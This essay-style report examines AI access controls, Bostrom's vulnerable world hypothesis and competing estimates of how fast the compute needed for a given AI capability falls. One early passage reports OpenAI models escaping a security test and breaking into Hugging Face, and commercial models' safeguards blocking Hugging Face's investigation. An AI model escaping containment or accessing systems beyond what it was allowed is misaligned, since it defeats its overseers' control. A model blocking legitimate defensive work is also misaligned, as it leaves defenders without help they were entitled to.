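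Hospitals, water utilities and ports are in a worse position because they often run old systems with few security staff. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that access to a powerful model does little for such organisations by itself. They also need tools that suit their equipment and engineers to install them, probably with government money. The paper likens unused time under access controls to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept infections low for about two years. China's vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few elderly people took them, so when the policy ended, many people died.

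Access controls can also hinder the defenders they are supposed to help. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests, so it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Aspen Digital cites this as one reason governments should concentrate on equipping defenders. It argues that restrictions on US models will achieve less and less as open-weight models approach their abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated that GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind the frontier.

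### When one attacker is enough

Biology may have no equivalent of a software patch, which a company can send to millions of computers. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent that someone designs with a fairly good protein model. A much better model might still fail to find a cure, even with thousands of copies running. They call such capabilities offence-dominant and concede that governments may have to restrict their spread altogether, perhaps even by halting some kinds of research.

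*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known statement of this worry. It holds that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

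States currently can't reliably stop every small group within their borders from breaking the law, and they can't reliably cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Threats of punishment won't deter all of them, so if a sufficiently destructive technology reaches enough people, some of those people will want to use it.

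A technology can be harder to use and still cause devastation if each use does more harm. Bostrom imagines that five people with modest skills could make a small nuclear bomb in a year. That would be terrible, but most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, he would expect devastation within a few years.

The arithmetic is unforgiving. If N groups each have an independent chance q of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is

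**1 − (1 − q)^N**

If q is one in a thousand, the yearly risk is 1% with ten groups, about 10% with a hundred and 63% with a thousand. A defence that stops nine attempts in ten brings the risk from a thousand groups back down to about 10%. If cheaper training then raises the number of groups to ten thousand, the risk is 63% again. (These values are only illustrative, and real groups wouldn't be fully independent.)

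Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might cut the risk of them devastating civilisation by only 5% or 10%. Halving their number helps only if it leaves fewer than a future technology would require to cause such devastation, and nobody knows whether it would require one malicious user or thousands. By the same reasoning, access controls that kept out half of the would-be attackers might have little effect on the risk.

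Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and some people doubt that the world is becoming more vulnerable in the way it describes. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied that nobody had produced data showing a trend towards small groups doing more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also warned that unlikely extreme cases tend to make bad policy. The lack of a trend is weak evidence about a technology that doesn't exist yet, but the warning about policy is persuasive because the remedies Bostrom considers are extreme. In one scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials watch for preparations for mass destruction.

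Access controls can still be useful if they only delay attackers. Bostrom notes that a new technology may require expertise and special equipment for several years before ordinary people can use it, and that a vulnerability closes if affordable protection arrives. If protection arrives three years after attackers get the capability, delaying the attackers by one year cuts the dangerous period from three years to two. If no protection is possible, the delay only postpones the danger.

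In that case, the access effect that made restricting the model seem necessary also undermines the restriction. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a joint pause by developers would probably work only while few of them could reach the capability, and that full control might be impossible even with strict oversight of computing power. Bostrom suggests restricting access to DNA synthesis machines instead of selling them to anyone who wants one. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order and refuse a dangerous order from a customer who had trained a model without anyone's permission.

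## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

The calculations so far assumed that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Recent estimates of that factor range from 3 to about 60. If chip prices stayed the same, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million after about four years at the lowest estimate and after little more than one year at the highest. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things and partly because outsiders know little about how much compute the leading companies use.

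### Catching up and pushing ahead

If a developer first reaches some capability with 10^25 FLOP and somebody else reaches it a year later with 10^24, catch-up progress at that level was tenfold over the year. A researcher can measure this with only a list of models and their release dates, test scores and training compute. Catch-up progress matters most for access controls because it includes anything that reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability.

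Frontier progress is the improvement in what the best methods can achieve with a very large budget. Measuring it properly would require finding out how much compute 2023 methods would have needed to match the best model of 2026. Nobody will pay for that experiment, so researchers instead train small models with old methods and extrapolate, or fit a formula to the models companies have released.

Catch-up progress can easily be faster than frontier progress. Followers know that the capability is possible, they often know roughly how the leader achieved it, and they can train on the leader's outputs. The first model may also have been trained inefficiently, and a follower could then match it with much less compute using ordinary methods. Secret methods have the opposite effect, since they advance only the frontier.

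### Estimates between 3 and 60

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others on models released between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises the paper as finding that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of capability fell about threefold each year. The figure excludes gains from post-training. The data also end shortly before April 2024, when, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast.

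Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out to measure capability over a longer period than any single benchmark allows. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new ones are too hard for old models, so the researchers put both on one scale with the formula

**score = σ(α × (C − D))**

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had no benchmarks in common.

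To get from capability to efficiency, they assumed that

**C = k × log(training compute) + b**

where b represents the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of models that differ mainly in size, calculated b for the other models, and looked at how quickly b rose. The answer was an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year.

The number is fragile because k is estimated from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families. For two models trained with the same compute, the logarithm of the efficiency gain is the difference in capability divided by k, so if the estimate of k is 50% too high, a true gain of 15 times will look like a gain of 6. Ho and colleagues also tried measuring the fall in compute directly at each level of capability. The results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and they thought the method too unreliable for the main part of the paper.

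Scher thinks the direct method is the better way to measure catch-up progress, and applied it to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. For each of several levels on the index, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in compute.

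The median across levels was 16× a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57×, hence the 60× in the title. After taking other studies into account, Scher forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true rate would be between 2× and 200×.

Two models from Alibaba illustrate such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on tests. A tenfold fall in 7.5 months is 40× a year. The comparison favors the newer model because, unlike the older one, it could reason at length before answering. But the two base models, before any post-training, were also about equally capable, so reasoning can't account for the whole difference.

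### Objections to the 60× figure

One critic argued that Scher's result came mostly from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, two models widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 on the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a week of algorithmic progress could not explain a difference that large.

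Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic conceded the point, but noted that the drop in the average was still large, given that probably only one of the removed models was influential.

The variation in the results is a harder objection to answer. The yearly fall was about 2× at one level of the index and 30,000× at another. When Scher included models with less certain compute figures, the estimate for one level was 17 digits long. An early version of the analysis produced rates such as 200× because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models. The method is especially vulnerable to such errors because it looks for the lowest compute at each level, so a figure that is wrongly low will look like a new record. Scher agreed that nobody should trust a particular number from this method, which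 is why the forecast has such a wide interval. But 11 of the 12 slopes were steeper than 3× per year.

The critic gave other reasons to think the estimate was too high. Later developers have had more time to train for the benchmarks in the index, and more of the test questions have leaked into training data. Scher accepted both as limitations. Later models also reason at greater length, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. Scher considered reasoning a genuine algorithmic advance and thought running costs were usually too small to matter to an attacker, citing a study in which AI models wrote working software exploits for about $24 each. The critic thought running costs would matter more for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

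Scher and the critic ended up making similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, or about $5.3 million of computing at $2 per H100-hour. Scher predicted that a year later the least compute used to train a model scoring 65 would be 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall, while maintaining that benchmark scores overstate real progress. Artificial Analysis revises its index, so current scores can't be compared directly with these forecasts. The critic doubted the 60× figure but also thought 3× was too low for catch-up progress.

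### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate progress that everyone shared from methods that only some companies had. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Their regression is

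**ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model**

where y is the score after a correction for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 for a score of 50% and 1 for a score of 73%. The period term is the same for all models released in one of three stretches of nine to twelve months. The developer term is a constant for each large company, and the model term is whatever the rest of the formula fails to explain. Mertens and colleagues estimated β at 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

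Dividing any of the last three terms by β converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. The period term was 0.69 higher for the newest models than for the oldest. Since 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) is about 7.5, a model from the first period needed about 7.5 times as much compute to perform as well as one from the last. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so shared progress was about 3.4× a year.

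All of this gain came between the first period and the middle one, whose term was 0.70. By this measure, shared methods did not improve from the middle period until early 2025. That is hard to believe, and suggests that the period terms also reflect changes in the kinds of models people released.

The differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's only 2.3 times. Within a single large company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation in performance and developers for 14%, while nearly half remained unexplained. Many of the models are versions of the same 211 base models, so the sample is less varied than 809 separately developed models would be.

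Mertens and colleagues then used the regression to explain both the rise in the best score and the fall in the compute of the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%.

| | Best model | Smallest model to score 15% |
|---|---|---|
| First and last model | Llama 2 70B, GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2, Minitron 4B |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
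| Change in log-odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| From shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| From the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change in log-odds (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the increase in compute could account for more than the entire improvement. By a related calculation, compute explained 77% of the performance of the best early model and 88% of GPT-4.5's. The paper's headline claim, that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier, is based on this calculation. The authors conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay ahead without more compute than its rivals.

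### Problems at the frontier end

That result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate equivalent to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. This is almost certainly much too high, because at 40% utilisation that much compute would have taken 100,000 H100s more than three years and cost about $5.6 billion. If the true figure was nearer 2 × 10^26 FLOP and β stayed the same, compute would account for about 1.9 points of the 2.5-point rise, rather than more than all of it.

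Because such estimates are uncertain, the paper also reports the analysis without them. DeepSeek V3 was then the best model, with a score of 73.2%, and compute still appeared to explain most of the improvement. But the paper lists V3's training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which is the result of applying the six-times rule to all 671 billion of its parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only 37 billion parameters per token, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, some 18 times less. With the corrected figure, and again keeping β the same, compute explains only about a quarter of the rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to V3. The same mistake probably makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is.

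Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression separately on the 61 models from major developers that had used the most compute. In that group β was 0.47 and the period term for the newest models was 0.80, which implies shared progress of about 50× over the same 20 months. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 4× to 700×, and errors in the compute figures tend to make β too low and the implied progress too high. Still, the regression gives little support to the headline claim that algorithms contributed only modestly at the frontier.

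### Problems at the cheap end

For small models, the reported fall in the compute needed to score 15% is 50-fold. That is about 6× a year over the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, or faster if the last model came out before the end of that period. Only a factor of 7.5 is progress shared across companies. Another factor of about 10 comes from comparing a Google model with one from Nvidia, whose models the regression treats as more efficient throughout the period. A small group gets that factor of 10 only if it can do what Nvidia did. The two factors multiply to about 75 rather than 50 because the Nvidia model scored slightly higher, which accounts for a factor of about 1.3, and because of rounding and the model term, which account for the small remainder.

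Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a better model with 15 billion parameters and retraining the remainder with the larger model as its teacher. The figure of 10^21.4 FLOP can only be for the retraining, because it is enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens. Catch-up progress properly includes such shortcuts, but only someone who has the larger model can use them.

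When Mertens and colleagues included small developers in their analysis, the fall in the compute needed grew from 50-fold to nearly 8,000-fold, or at least 60× a year. If the starting point was the same, the model trained with the least compute used about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, a third of what it takes to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens. That much compute costs around $22. Nobody is likely to have trained a model from scratch to that standard for so little, so the figure probably leaves out the training of an earlier model that this one was built on.

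A score of 15% is also very low. It is corrected for guessing, and is equivalent to answering about 24% of the questions correctly. Someone who picked at random would get about 10%, because most MMLU-Pro questions have ten possible answers. Mertens and colleagues chose this threshold because a model had passed it by January 2023, which gave them a long record. The compute needed for expert-level work may not fall at the same rate.

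### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper by Ho and others | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 4.2 years |
| Mertens and colleagues, period term | Progress shared by all developers | 3.4× | 3.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Quality of methods across many benchmarks | 6× | 2.6 years |
| Mertens and colleagues, major developers | Cheapest model to score 15% | at least 6× | at most 2.6 years |
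| MIRI, median | Cheapest model at each level | 16× | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | Cheapest model at each level | 57× | 1.1 years |
| Mertens and colleagues, all developers | Cheapest model to score 15% | at least 60× | at most 1.1 years |

The lower figures mostly describe the average improvement in methods across many developers, while the higher ones describe the model trained with the least compute. Such a model usually benefits from good methods, a capable developer and some luck, and sometimes from a teacher model or an error in the data. For access controls, the relevant figure is the least compute anyone has actually needed, since it takes only one group to produce a dangerous model. However, a group planning to train such a model can't count on matching that record.

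Studies of pretraining alone miss a growing part of the progress. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss at the end of pretraining. But their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. An estimate based on loss would count none of the gains from reinforcement learning. Using test scores instead would include those gains, but would overstate the fall in compute if the estimate left out the compute used for reinforcement learning.

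Developers can also train small models to do well on particular tests. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress rose from 7.5× to 11×, and the efficiency gap between a company's best and worst models widened from 41× to 186×. They suggest that some developers had concentrated on mathematics. Anyone training a model for a dangerous task could do the same, so the compute needed for a specialised capability may fall faster than the compute needed for general ability. But some of the gain on a well-known test comes from practising for that test, and would not help with laboratory work or breaking into a network.

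None of these studies shows that the savings in compute are the same at every training budget. Some new methods may save a large share of compute only in very large training runs, and identifying them would require laboratory tests of individual methods.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, described progress at the frontier very differently from Mertens and colleagues. Kaplan had led the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which did much to persuade AI companies to train larger models. In the 2026 paper, he published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models and discussed whether companies could use such figures to agree on limits to the pace of development.

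The article also reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account, adds that many took far less. It also reports Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any one training run. The 10^26 FLOP figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) attributes to Anthropic.

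By 2023, GPT-4 had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP therefore used less than ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Between the two, models went from answering questions to doing days of skilled work. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to an increase of 0.79 in log-odds, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%. Compute alone can't explain the improvement in those models.

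Kaplan's view has independent support. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, as saying that compute efficiency appeared to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models such as o1 because they had no data on the compute these models use when answering. When they added ten of them, progress at the frontier depended less on scale.

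Their data also stop in March 2025, so each account could be right about a different period. But the errors in their compute figures make their conclusion doubtful even for the earlier period. Kaplan knows how much compute Anthropic used, so his account is the better guide to the frontier in 2026.

It doesn't give a rate of catch-up progress. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not said which new algorithms it used or how much each contributed. A small group with $100 million could buy about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which may be enough to train some of these Claude models, but it would also need Anthropic's methods. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A model's FLOP count doesn't include the compute used to find the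 methods it uses.

Some of the strongest models may also be exceptions to the 10^26 figure. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of the compute behind leading models, pointed out in reply to backslashN that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could have exceeded that figure.

### Which way the errors push each estimate

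On the day that Kaplan's article came out, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, as 自由時報 reports. Nesov, for example, had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first Opus 4 models, and now thinks the true figure may be about a quarter of that. If other estimates of closed models are too high for the same reasons, the effect on a study depends on where in the data the errors fall:

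**measured fall = true fall × (overestimate for the first model ÷ overestimate for the later model)**

If both figures are three times too high, the errors cancel out. If only the earlier one is, a true fall of 20× will look like 60×, and if only the later one is, it will look like about 7×.

The threefold estimate for 2012–2023 is the least affected, because McCandlish's statement concerns much newer models. In the sixfold estimate, k is unaffected because Meta published the details of its Llama models. But overestimating a closed model's compute makes its methods look less efficient than they were. Outsiders' overestimates may have grown as companies became more secretive. If so, the true rate is above sixfold.

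Scher's estimate is more likely to err in the other direction. Large companies tend to reach a capability level first, often with closed models, and overestimating the compute used for one of those models makes the later fall look steeper. Overestimating a later model's compute usually matters less, because a model that seems to have used more compute than earlier ones doesn't set a record. But it can hide a real record by a closed model, which would make the measured fall too small. Scher also left out some closed models for lack of reliable figures. One was o1, which would have reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute, so including it would have made the fall at that level less steep. The critic expected such omissions usually to make the fall look too small, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

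In Mertens and colleagues' analysis, overestimating the compute of the newest closed models overstates how much compute contributes at the frontier and understates how much algorithms do. GPT-4.5 has a large negative model term, as we would expect if its compute figure were far too high. Their 50-fold fall at the low-compute end compares two models whose sizes are public, so Anthropic's disclosure doesn't affect it. The main uncertainty there is how much of the larger Nvidia model's training compute should count towards the small one's.

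## Whether small training runs share in the gains

Some training methods, which researchers call scale-dependent, can save little compute in a small run but a great deal in a large one. They matter for access controls because a small group gets only the savings possible on its own budget. If most progress came from methods that work best in very large runs, existing capabilities would get cheaper for outsiders more slowly than the usual estimates suggest.

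### Savings that grow with the size of the run

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same result. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function of compute, f(C), rather than a single number. If the old method needs compute C to reach some result, the new one needs C ÷ f(C). A test in a small run shows how much compute the method will save in a large one only when f(C) is the same at every C.

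The team, which includes all three authors of *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared two designs of language model. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, so a detail from the top of a page has to survive hundreds of updates to be useful at the bottom. A Transformer, the design that replaced it after 2017, uses attention to look back directly at whichever earlier tokens matter. The researchers trained small models of both kinds and fitted a curve to each:

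**Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)**

**LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)**

L is the loss, and 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach on this text. Setting the left side to 2.5 and solving for C gives the compute a Transformer needs to get within 2.5 of that minimum. The answer is (86.2 ÷ 2.5)^(1 ÷ 0.093), or about 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP. An LSTM needs 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP, about 25 times as much.

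| Loss above the minimum | Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 7× |
| 2.5 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 25× |
| 1.5 | 8.3 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^21 | about 200× |

With equal exponents, the gain would be the same in every row. Because the Transformer's loss falls faster, its advantage grows about 2.4-fold each time its own budget grows tenfold. (The published coefficients are rounded. The researchers' own figures for the first two rows are 7.9× and 29×.)

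### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

In a 2024 paper, Anson Ho and others estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient in their use of training compute between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to see how much it contributes. They measured how much more compute a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach a loss of 5.3 when they replaced a modern component with an older one.

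Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87×, came from changing where the network performs normalisation, which keeps its internal numbers in a manageable range. A modern optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, gave 1.67×, and a better way of marking each token's position gave 1.44×. A newer activation function, one of the simple operations inside the network, gave 1.17×.

When multiplied together, the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. The direct comparison showed that it was only 7.9 times as efficient. (This comparison is in the first row of the table, since a loss of 5.3 is 3.4 above the minimum.) The researchers suggest that components work best with others of their own generation. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car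 than it did in a Model T, so a test that swapped only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

They then trained both an early-style and a modern Transformer at a range of sizes. The two had almost the same scaling exponent (0.089 and 0.093), so the newer components save roughly the same share of compute in small runs as in large ones. Only the move from LSTMs to Transformers changed the exponent much.

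The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide their compute between a larger model and more training text. In a 2020 paper on scaling laws, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. A developer with 100 times as much compute would use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as many tokens of text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that it was better to increase both equally, by 10 times each in this example. They demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla, so the correction is known as the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling.

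The earlier advice did little harm in small runs. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, correcting it saves a factor of about 1.2 in a run of 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and more than 40 at 10^25.

To reconstruct the whole period, the team extrapolated its results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which it took as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. At that size it attributes a gain of 352× to Transformers, 3.7× to Chinchilla scaling and 2.6× to everything else it counted, for a total of about 3,360×. The gains multiply, so the team compares their logarithms. Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, the two scale-dependent changes, account for 88% of the total by that measure. The 22,000× figure is still about 6.5 times as large as this total. Better data, inventions the team didn't test or an error in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

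For tiny models the gain is much smaller. The measured gain is 7.9×, or about 76× with generous published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisers, which split text into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small ones. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have contributed only a 20-fold gain over a decade in which chips improved 32-fold.

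This undercuts the assumption in *Meek Models* that a developer with $1,000 benefits as much from better algorithms each year as one with hundreds of millions. If the later paper is right, the poorer developer catches up more slowly than *Meek Models* predicts.

### Extrapolating from very small models

The models in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight V100s, an old Nvidia chip. The largest run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the six-times rule, so the 2023 estimate extends the fitted curves to a budget about 65,000 times larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, calls an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic and notes that the team was short of compute. Even the 29× figure probably goes beyond the data, since the LSTM curve reaches that loss at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP and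 the largest LSTM run used about 10^17.

Small errors in the exponents make a large difference over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the fitted losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The LSTM's exponent is especially doubtful because researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers but have hardly studied how best to scale LSTMs.

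The paper's first version went further and extrapolated to the 2025 compute frontier. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of that version, described progress for small models as several orders of magnitude smaller than people had thought. The revised abstract says only that this progress was "far slower".

Other research supports the general idea, though not always the numbers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the Transformer's advantage at about 77× for 2017 training budgets, and cite a separate team's estimate of 20× to 50× at around 10^19 FLOP. They count mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, but this gain may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain was larger and grew with compute. One found a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found 20× at 10^20 FLOP.

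Some methods favour small runs. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor training text helped at small compute budgets, but a developer with enough compute did best without filtering.

### Why the choice of comparison matters

Gundlach and colleagues use an example to show that a rate of algorithmic progress means little unless the researcher states the baseline. Suppose mixture-of-experts Transformers grow larger each year but don't otherwise change. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. It doesn't improve at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the gain over them stays at twofold.

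In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) applies the point to how AI companies probably measure their own progress. In a hypothetical example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the new methods seem about 3× as efficient. Part of that gain exists only because the second run was larger. To exclude that part, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at a constant budget is 2.5×.

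Davidson asks whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves rapidly without more chips. Scale dependence makes this less likely, but Davidson thinks the effect is small if companies compare each model with a recent predecessor, because training budgets don't grow much in between. The LSTM comparison showed such a large difference because it covered a huge range of compute. Davidson uses only illustrative numbers and asks companies to publish real ones.

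For access controls, the relevant comparison is between a small group's budget and a leading developer's. These two budgets are much closer to each other than either is to the budgets used in the experiments.

### Who counts as small

Gundlach and colleagues found a 3,360-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs less than $20,000 at $2 per H100-hour. A group with $10 million can afford about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 500 times as much, so it would benefit fully from both of the scale-dependent changes they identified, which anyone can read about. This is an inference from the paper, which includes no experiments near that size, but it suggests that the paper's conclusion about small developers applies more to hobbyists than to a funded group.

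Future methods could still favour the largest developers. For example, a new method might cut the compute needed for some result tenfold in a run of 10^26 FLOP, but the saving might shrink by a factor of 2.4 with each tenfold cut in the compute budget, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does on the fitted curves. A run of 10^26 FLOP is a high estimate for a leading developer, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less, according to a post by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that 机器之心 reports.

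| Budget | Training compute (FLOP) | Saving from the new method |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 7 × 10^25 | 8.7× |
| $10 million | 7 × 10^24 | 3.6× |
| $1 million | 7 × 10^23 | 1.5× |
| $1,000 | 7 × 10^20 | none |

A group at the top of the range gets nearly the full benefit of the Transformer, one at the bottom gets little, and the hobbyist would do better with the old method. But the Transformer is an extreme case. Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved about the same share of compute at every size.

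Scale dependence also can't explain away the high estimates of catch-up progress. Those studies track ever smaller runs that reach the same level of capability, so any savings they show came from smaller runs. A small group could also have afforded many of these runs, including the one for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

### What the gains consist of

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text the same and counted only arithmetic operations, which leaves out much of what makes training cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a broader account, though Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disclaims any expertise in training language models. Byrnes agrees that the core learning method has improved less than people think. He puts the gain since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction.

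Engineers made some of the remaining progress by finding ways for models to handle much longer texts and by writing software that makes fuller use of each chip. The savings from that software are limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. Developers also improved the training data by filtering it, paying experts to write it or generating it with stronger models. Methods such as reinforcement learning gave models new abilities, a kind of progress that Byrnes thinks is hard to express as a saving in compute.

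As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Training nanochat costs $73, for three hours on eight H100s. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall could break down as follows:

**6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning method) × 2.5 (use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600**

The individual factors are guesses, but excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the cost still fell 100-fold in seven years, nearly halving each year. None of this came from replacing LSTMs, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Nanochat's training run was tiny, at roughly 3 × 10^19 FLOP, so small runs have clearly shared in some of the gains. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, similarly credit algorithms with a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026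 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss.

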